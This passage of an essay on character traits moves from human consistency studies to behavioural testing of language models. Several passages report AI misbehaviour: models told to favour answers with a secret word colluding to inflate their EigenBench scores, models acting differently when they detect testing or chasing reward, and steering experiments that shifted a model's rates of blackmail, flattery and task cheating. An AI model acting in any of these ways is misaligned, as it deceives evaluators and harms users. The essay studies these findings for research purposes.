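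The mathematics is simple if each test score has two parts, the child's lasting level of honesty and whatever is peculiar to that test. Suppose two tests correlate at *r*. The lasting part then accounts for a share *r* of the variation in scores, and the peculiar part for 1 − *r*. When we add up *n* tests, the lasting part is the same each time, so its variance grows with *n*². The peculiar parts are unrelated and partly cancel, so their variance grows only with *n*. The correlation between two totals of *n* tests is therefore:

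*R = n²r / (n²r + n(1 − r)) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With nine tests and the 0.23 from the honesty tests, it gives:

*R = (9 × 0.23) / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 2.07 / 2.84 ≈ 0.73*

With twenty-five tests the correlation would be about 0.88. So a child who cheats more than others on nine tests will probably do so on another nine.

But aggregation does not make single acts much easier to predict. On the same assumptions, even a child's average over an unlimited number of tests would correlate with the next single test at only √0.23, or about 0.48. So Epstein can be right that averages are highly predictable even though Mischel is right that individual actions are not.

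The result also depends on how varied the tests are. If all nine take place in the same classroom, the total may measure only honesty in that classroom. Averages over many days of ordinary life have a similar weakness, because most people spend those days in much the same places. Doris accepts that people behave consistently under such conditions but attributes much of that consistency to the situations.

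William Fleeson asked people to report several times a day how they were behaving, such as how talkative or hard-working they were. He found that a typical person's behaviour varied widely from moment to moment, but each person's average stayed very stable from week to week. This supports whole trait theory's view of traits as distributions of states. On this view, an extravert can spend an afternoon in silence, so long as she has more talkative and energetic hours than most people.

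People's behaviour can also change from one situation to another while their ranking relative to one another stays the same. W. W. Norton gives the example of a party and a queue at a government office. Nearly everyone talks more at the party, but whoever talks most there will probably also talk most in the queue.

Stable averages and rankings are easier to accept as evidence of talkativeness than of honesty. A child who cheats on three of every ten tests has a stable average, but few people would call her honest, even if everyone else cheats more. Alfano distinguishes high-fidelity virtues, such as honesty and loyalty, which require near-perfect conduct, from low-fidelity virtues, such as generosity. A generous person need only be more disposed to give than not when there is good reason to. The same record could therefore be consistent enough for generosity but not for honesty.

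### If this situation, then that behaviour

An average can also hide a pattern. Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright observed children at a summer treatment camp and recorded how aggressively each behaved in particular situations, such as when another child teased him or an adult warned him. They described each child by a profile of statements of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". Here are invented figures for two boys, each observed ten times in each situation.

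| Situation | Aggressive responses by Ben | Aggressive responses by Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Another child teases him | 8 | 1 |
| Another child approaches him | 2 | 2 |
| An adult warns him | 1 | 8 |
| Total out of 30 | 11 | 11 |

The boys have the same total, and neither is consistent across situations. But if the same differences appeared the following summer, a counsellor could use them to predict when each boy would lose his temper. The boys' inconsistency would therefore not show that they lacked lasting dispositions.

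Mischel and Shoda thought observers often group situations in the wrong way. A bowling alley and an office look different, but a man who feels criticised in both may become defensive in both. His behaviour would look inconsistent if classified by place, but might not to an observer who knew when he felt criticised. However, the observer would need evidence of those feelings other than the defensiveness itself, or he could make anyone look consistent.

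These profiles are compatible with Doris's local traits, since each conditional may hold only in a narrow kind of situation. Christian Miller's mixed traits are broader. They combine good and bad tendencies that operate in many situations. The same woman might be ready to help when she is in a good mood and reluctant when she might embarrass herself. She would then help on some occasions and not others because of tendencies she has throughout her life, and neither "compassionate" nor "callous" would describe her well.

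### Alston on traits and desires

Mischel explained the differences between people partly by what they expect and value. In 1975 the philosopher William Alston, in *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*, argued that this was a more fundamental change than replacing broad traits with narrow ones. Some trait words describe how often a response follows a situation. To call a man very cooperative, for example, is to say that he complies with most reasonable requests, so it would be contradictory to add that he rarely does. But a man can have a strong need for close relationships and rarely do anything to form them, perhaps because he is afraid of rejection.

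Chisholm and Geach pointed out that what a belief leads someone to do depends on what he wants. Alston adds that a desire and a belief together produce only a tendency to act, which a stronger tendency may override. In his example, someone wants to go to a party and to finish a paper. The first desire inclines him towards the garage and the second towards his study. If he goes to his study, it is still true that he wanted to go to the party.

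Constant desires can therefore produce inconsistent conduct. Suppose a pupil called Rose wants to win, wants to play fair and is afraid of getting caught. Her wish to play fair always has a strength of 2, and her fear has a strength of 10 multiplied by the chance she sees of getting caught. She cheats if and only if:

*value of winning > 2 + 10 × perceived chance of getting caught*

A good homework mark is worth 4 to her, and she sees a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, so she copies, because 4 is more than 2.5. Winning a party game is worth only 1, so she doesn't peek, although the risk is the same. A good exam mark is worth 6, but the teacher is watching and she puts the risk of getting caught at 50 per cent, so she doesn't copy, because 6 is less than 7.

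If "honest" means rarely cheating when given the opportunity, in any setting, Rose's record counts directly against calling her honest. But it doesn't count against her wish to play fair, which was equally strong in all three cases and helped to stop her cheating in the party game and the exam. Alston makes the same point about aggression. Children who are aggressive at home but not in the playground lack a general disposition to behave aggressively, but they may have an equally strong need for aggression in both places and stronger reasons to control it in the playground.

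Alston also argues that some low correlations do not count even against traits defined by frequency. When a questionnaire disagrees with direct observation, one of them may be a bad measure. A low correlation between different ways of showing a trait does not count against it either, since highly creative people are seldom equally creative in music and in science. But it does count against such a trait if the frequency of the relevant behaviour changes greatly between ordinary situations. Hartshorne and May's tests varied the kind of dishonesty as well as the setting, so some of the inconsistency they found may only show that children who cheat have favourite ways of doing it.

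When the evidence counts against a broad trait, a narrower one, such as aggressiveness at home, can often replace it. Alston therefore thinks that studies of consistency could never show that all traits of this kind are useless. He thinks that whether to describe people by such traits or by their desires and beliefs depends on which theory best explains why people act.

This defence makes claims about desires harder to refute. If Rose copied in the exam, an observer could say that she cared more about the mark than he had thought, or that she expected the teacher to look away. Alston accepts that evidence can count against a claim about someone's desires only through the whole theory that connects desires with beliefs and actions, and that such theories are difficult to test. The observer can make the test stricter by asking Rose before the exam how likely she thinks she is to get caught.

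### What inconsistency implies for each account

Whether a summary of what someone has done is true doesn't depend on how they behave in other situations. Hampshire could therefore accept all these experiments and still call a man generous based on his record so far. The experiments would affect only the expectation that he will keep acting generously when his circumstances change.

The experiments are a greater threat to Ryle's inference-tickets. If broad traits are rare, many of the inferences people make about how someone will act in new circumstances are unjustified. But Ryle's account of what a trait is could still be right, since local traits also concern what someone would do. The experiments show at most that fewer people have broad traits than he supposed.

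Low correlations between tests do not by themselves show that few people are honest or compassionate. Suppose everyone returned money in 90 per cent of cases and the lapses occurred at random. Everyone would be fairly honest, but the correlation between any two tests would be zero because nobody would be more honest than anyone else. On Manley and Wasserman's proportion account, whether people have such a trait depends on how often they behave well across a suitable range of cases. The evidence against widespread compassion therefore has to come from rates of helping, such as the 10 per cent rate among hurried seminarians.

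Those who take traits to be inner causes can say that hurry masked the seminarians' compassion, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. An experiment that records only who stopped to help cannot refute this. It also cannot distinguish their view from Ryle's, because both could predict the same rates of helping. A stable profile like Ben's is evidence that something in him lasts from one summer to the next, but it does not show whether that something is a set of beliefs and desires or a habit.

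Interpretationists, and those who take traits to be ways of acting for reasons, can use Alston's reply. They can accept that Rose's conduct varies and look for lasting concerns that make sense of the variation. To test such an interpretation, an observer needs to see her in situations where her concerns would lead her to act differently. The cashier's forty returns all happened under one camera, so they do not provide such a test.

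## What behavioural tests of language models measure

Researchers can give a language model, a program trained to continue text, thousands of invented situations in an afternoon, whereas an employer learns how a cashier treats overpayments only when a customer overpays. Researchers can also present each situation separately, so that no answer influences the next. This should make it much easier to collect a varied sample of behaviour, but many researchers have begun with the questionnaires psychologists give to people.

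### Personality questionnaires

Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues gave personality tests to 18 models. The first version of their study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), reports that some models' scores were reliable and valid under particular prompts. A test is reliable if questions about the same trait get matching answers, and valid if the score reflects that trait. The evidence was stronger for larger models and for instruction-tuned ones, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The researchers could also shift a model's apparent personality in a chosen direction.

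Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement of the study, *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, calls it the first scientifically validated personality test for popular chatbots. The abstract of the version published in 2025, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, says that the style of a model's answers "can mimic" human traits. The results do not rule out mimicking in the philosophers' sense, in which the disposition is absent, although the researchers probably did not mean the word that way.

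Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and a model might do the same. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested for this by comparing items that point in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. They assume that each answer has the form:

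*answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise*

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and k is 1 for items of the first kind and −1 for items of the second. The bias b is a tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the item's content. Suppose two respondents answer on a scale from 1 to 5, so m = 3.

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait (θ) | Bias (b) |
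|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worrier | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Someone who agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A questionnaire with only the first item would give both models the same score. With both items, half the difference between the answers shows how far the trait lies from the midpoint, and the average of the answers shows the bias.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed with items expressing worry tended to disagree with those expressing calm. The correlation between average agreement with the two sets was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. Bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, where ρ is this correlation. That share is 9 per cent for the people and 84 per cent for the models. Across all five traits in the inventory,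 it ranged from 9 to 16 per cent for people and from 81 to 90 per cent for models.

The researchers also used 24 measures of attitudes to risk, some of which were tasks rather than questions. For example, a model that always picks the lottery labelled B will look fond of risk if B is always the riskier one. The models' answers were consistent enough to pass as evidence of a trait on tests whose items nearly all pointed the same way, but the consistency fell to about zero on balanced tests, for both tasks and questionnaires.

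More capable models showed less bias, but still more than people did. On a measure of bias across the balanced tests, the average person scored 0.09, the ten proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.48. Ten proprietary models is a small sample, and the study covers only personality and risk.

Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within one kind of test. A lasting tendency to choose high numbers is itself a disposition, but it does not show whether a model is neurotic. The questionnaires therefore detect a disposition but mislabel it as a trait such as neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models have other dispositions that tests designed for them might find.

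Their result does not directly contradict Serapio-García's, because they tested each model once, in its default state. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, Serapio-García and colleagues checked validity by prompting a model to adopt different demographic identities. A questionnaire may put the characters a model plays in a sensible order and still fail to distinguish one model from another.

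### Self-descriptions and conduct

Serapio-García says in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) that his method can test how well an evaluation "can predict behaviour in the real world". In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) applied a test of this kind to 12 instruction-tuned models, comparing their questionnaire scores with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and was then given the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion, to see whether it would change its answer.

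Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait a model reported and its behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent went in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often it gave in to the user. The largest models came closer to the human pattern, with a match of 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for the largest Qwen model, so results for newer models could be better. Only the largest Qwen model was clearly above chance.

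Han and colleagues' method assumes that a trait leads to the same behaviour in a model as in a person. A model might correctly describe itself as agreeable, meaning polite and patient, and still keep to its answer about a moral dilemma. The low figures could then mean that models' traits combine differently from people's.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by deriving the behaviour from the questionnaire item itself. The researchers turned "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes", for example, into a chatbot's claim that it recommends doing this. From 155 such claims about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, they produced 2,262 dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot. Three people checked each dilemma, and ten others chose between its two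 courses of action. The researchers then sampled 20 answers to each dilemma from 25 models, telling the models to commit to one course, and used another model to classify the answers.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This comparison used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, so that a model could not simply follow an obvious social norm. In a dilemma outside the comparison, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked his savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking.

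The midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to choosing the impulsive option in half the dilemmas, since more tempting impulsive options would raise every model's rate. This does not affect the finding that models' self-ratings often failed to predict how they ranked against each other in the dilemmas. But the study covers only single pieces of advice, and a model that recommends impulsive purchases might be careful when spending its own budget, just as a cautious man may tell his friends to take risks.

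Even when people split evenly over a dilemma, a model on average gave the same recommendation in more than 91 per cent of its answers. A model can be this consistent on each dilemma and still be cautious about holidays but reckless about office quarrels.

Self-descriptions may reveal what developers trained a model to claim. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, and compared the results with ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The proprietary models' ratings were closest to those of characters such as the android Data in *Star Trek*. Prama and colleagues also compared the models' claims to be precise and kind with known failures, such as inventing facts and flattering users. They conclude that the same training shapes both the self-ratings and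 the models' behaviour, so the ratings are not neutral measurements of that behaviour.

### How EigenBench ranks models

Another method has models judge each other's answers instead of describing themselves. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) starts with a group of models, a set of scenarios and a "constitution", which is a list of criteria for a value such as kindness. Most of the scenarios are questions posted on Reddit. Two models answer a question without seeing the criteria. A third model, which is given the constitution but not told which models wrote the answers, comments on each answer and then picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge does this twice, once with the answers in each order, and if it prefers a different answer the second time, the researchers record a tie.

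The next step is to find numbers that reproduce these judgments. Each model *j* receives a list of numbers, vⱼ, which the researchers call its disposition, and each judge *i* receives another, uᵢ, called its lens. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the strength of *j*'s answers in the eyes of *i*. Leaving ties aside, the odds that judge *i* prefers *j* to *k* are:

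*P(i prefers j) / P(i prefers k) = exp(uᵢ · vⱼ − uᵢ · vₖ)*

Suppose one model has the disposition (2, 0) and another has (1, 1). A judge whose lens is (1, 0.5) gives them strengths of 2 and 1.5, and prefers the first by odds of about 1.65 to 1. A judge whose lens is (0.5, 1) gives them strengths of 1 and 1.5, and prefers the second by the same odds. The method can therefore represent judges who understand kindness differently. A computer adjusts all the numbers to fit the recorded judgments as closely as possible.

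Finally, the researchers combine the judges' opinions, giving more weight to judges that themselves score well. If Tᵢⱼ is the share of its trust that judge *i* gives to model *j*, the scores t must satisfy:

*tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢTᵢⱼ*

Suppose there are only two models, A and B, which also serve as the judges. A gives itself 80 per cent of its trust, and B gives A 60 per cent. Weighting the judges equally would give A a score of 0.7. Under the formula, the two scores sum to 1 and A's score equals 0.8 times itself plus 0.6 times B's, so A scores 0.75. The weighting assumes that kinder models are better judges of kindness. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a similar assumption may be false for other traits, such as plain speaking.

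The study tested eight models, with about 30,000 comparisons for each constitution. The rankings differed markedly from the models' ratings of themselves. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness and came sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating and came third. Seven people, including some of the authors, also compared answers, and on average their verdicts differed from the models' about as much as from each other's. This is some evidence, though from a small group, that the model judges respond to more than a style that only models rate highly.

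### Whether the fitted numbers are a disposition

Chang and colleagues compute vⱼ from judgments of answers a model has already given, much as Buss and Craik counted acts people had already performed. The scores are also relative to the group, as Buss and Craik's were. If every model gave equally kind answers, each would receive the same middling score, however kind the answers were.

The individual numbers in vⱼ have no meaning on their own. Doubling the first number in every disposition and halving the first number in every lens leaves all the products the same, so the new numbers fit the data exactly as well. The data determine only the predictions calculated from the dispositions and lenses together.

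These predictions can, however, extend beyond the record. Chang and colleagues choose how many numbers to use by checking how well the fitted values predict comparisons they had set aside. They also tried other kinds of scenario, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of five models for kindness on three sets, but Grok 4 moved from fourth on the Reddit questions to second on requests volunteers had written for a chatbot. An observer who uses the fitted numbers to predict the next comparison is therefore treating them as one of Ryle's inference-tickets, which seems reasonable for similar questions but riskier for new kinds.

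The scores predict which answers the judges will prefer. A model's disposition to produce preferred answers depends on the judges, as a key's disposition to open a door depends on the lock. Chang and colleagues illustrate the danger by instructing some models to use a secret word and to favour any answer that contained it. These models scored higher as their number grew, though their answers presumably became no kinder.

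### The model and the character it plays

A user can give a model a persona, a character to keep up in its answers, such as a Taoist or Martin Luther King. To find out how much of a kindness score comes from the persona, Chang and colleagues scored all 25 combinations of five models and five personas, one of them neutral. The persona explained 79 per cent of the variance in the scores and the underlying model 21 per cent. They conclude that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

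The calculation attributes only the differences between the models' average scores to the model, and everything else to the persona.

| | Neutral persona | Empathetic persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each model's average is 1 away from the overall mean of 3, so the variance between models is 1. The variance is 4 within model A and 0 within model B, an average of 2. By Chang and colleagues' method, the persona therefore explains two thirds of the variance. But half of that share arises because A responds to the empathetic prompt and B does not, a difference that depends as much on the models as on the prompt.

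The 79 per cent may likewise include differences in how the five models respond to the same persona. It also depends on the choice of personas. All of them were meant to be positive, and adding a cruel one would probably have raised the persona's share.

In another experiment, a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was given 20 historical personas and produced 20 different "dispositions". The judges rated the King persona kindest and the Lenin and Nietzsche personas least kind. It is more natural to say that the model is disposed to write kindly when told to be King and less kindly when told to be Lenin than to treat each "disposition" as a trait of the model, which would make it both very kind and rather unkind. Similarly, an actor can be disposed to rage on stage as Lear without being an angry man.

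An actor has a life offstage, however, and it is less clear what a model is like when it is not playing a character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the view that the model is only a simulator of characters, and then a newer theory, the persona selection model. On this theory, the helpful assistant that users normally talk to is a privileged persona, because developers have trained the model to return to it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) draws a similar contrast between this assistant and a model told only "You are a pirate". One can explain what the pirate says by the instruction and the model's tendency to continue text, without supposing that the pirate believes or wants anything. The assistant's dispositions are richer, and come from training as well as instructions.

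This suggests ascribing a trait to whatever keeps it when other things change. Chang and colleagues compared a small Llama model with two altered versions, one prompted to be loving and the other trained further to be loving. The original scored 1426, the prompted version 1579 and the trained version 1573, so the scores hardly distinguish the two altered versions. Yet if someone deleted the prompt, the prompted version would presumably go back to answering as the original does, while the trained version would still give loving answers. If a trait is a lasting disposition, there is more reason to ascribe it to the trained version. The prompted version's disposition belongs to the model and prompt together, and lasts as long as they stay together.

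Observers may also see a character where there is none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that people attributed understanding and empathy to ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot. A user's strong impression that a chatbot is kind is therefore weak evidence about either the model or the persona.

### Whether good answers amount to character

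Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that even a long record of good answers would not show that a model has character. A model might give the right answer because it represents the relevant value, because it is responding to a cue that was associated with approval in training, or because it is pursuing a reward. An examiner who sees only the answer cannot tell which. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

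Zare argues that current models lack what is required for character, defined as a stable and integrated organisation of emotional dispositions. On Zare's account, an agent needs three things to have character: something at stake, so that events can go well or badly for it; a continuous history, because people become courageous or resentful through their experiences; and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. A chatbot can retrieve a note that a user once helped it, but Zare doubts that this amounts to gratitude unless the event has changed the chatbot's commitments.

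The point about ambiguous outputs applies to people too. We cannot identify the cashier's disposition from forty returns, but nobody infers that she has no character. The claim that models lack character must therefore rest on the three conditions. Zare argues that these conditions are necessary but acknowledges not having demonstrated it.

Requiring an agent to form new memories or have something at stake looks too strict for some traits. A woman who can no longer form new memories may still be kind, and a dying man with nothing left to gain or lose may still be honest. Someone who thinks models can have traits could add that a trained assistant shows much the same values across conversations, so those values are more stable than a passing mood. On Ryle's account, a model that would tell the truth across a wide enough range of circumstances is truthful, even if it lacks a past.

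Zare would answer that the agent does not maintain its persona, which others can adjust, and cites a finding by Grgur Kovač and colleagues that the values models express become less stable as conversations lengthen. This finding is a good reason to doubt that particular models have lasting values, but further training might fix the instability without giving them a body or a biography. The reply to Zare seems right about honesty but is much less convincing about courage and gratitude, since it is hard to see how anyone could be brave with nothing to lose or grateful without having received anything.

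### Causes inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal workings far more easily than a person's brain. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes how to find a direction in these numbers that goes with altruism, using the model Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers collect pairs of altruistic and non-altruistic responses to the same questions. Another model rates each response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and the researchers keep only pairs in which the altruistic one scores at least 50 and the other less. They average the activations over each response and then compute:

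*direction = average of (altruistic activations − non-altruistic activations)*

If a layer had only two activations, which averaged (5, 2) for the altruistic responses and (1, 2) for the others, the direction would be the difference, (4, 0). Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations while it writes, and see whether its answers change. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses such directions to audit open-weight models for the five main personality traits and for faults such as flattery.

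A direction in a model's activations that accompanies altruistic answers might be a by-product that causes nothing. Researchers can test whether it affects the answers by changing it while keeping the prompt the same. Zare reports that when Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues altered representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rates of blackmail, flattery and cheating on tasks changed. Outputs alone, without this intervention, could not have shown that these representations were among the causes.

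Steering can also create a new disposition. Adding the altruism direction may make a selfish model generous, so generosity under steering doesn't show that the model was generous before. To find out whether the direction explains a model's ordinary generosity, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the generosity disappears. Even then, the direction would depend on another model's ratings of which responses were altruistic, so any mistakes in those ratings could carry over into it. Zare also points out that a model can represent fear because it is writing about a frightened character.

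Directions in a model's activation space may help to show whether a trait belongs to the model or to a persona. *Where is the Mind?* hypothesises that single directions influence behaviour in most contexts, that several together specify a general profile, and that some profiles are stable regions to which the model tends to return. If so, the model contains the causal basis for many characters, and a prompt selects among them. The model's own traits would then be those of the region it settles into when no one tells it which character to play.

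Zare proposes an experiment that could test for such stability. Researchers would push a model's activations away from their usual state, hold them there for a while, and then stop. They would then check whether the model returned to its earlier behaviour in situations that did not repeat the original prompt. A return would be weak evidence on its own, so they would need to compare the model with a second one that behaved the same way in ordinary tests but for a different reason. The prompted and trained versions of Llama would make a suitable pair. If only the trained version recovered, that would be evidence of a lasting disposition, but if both recovered identically, the experiment would have failed to distinguish them. Recovery would not show that the disposition was good, because a model trained to be cruel might recover just as reliably.
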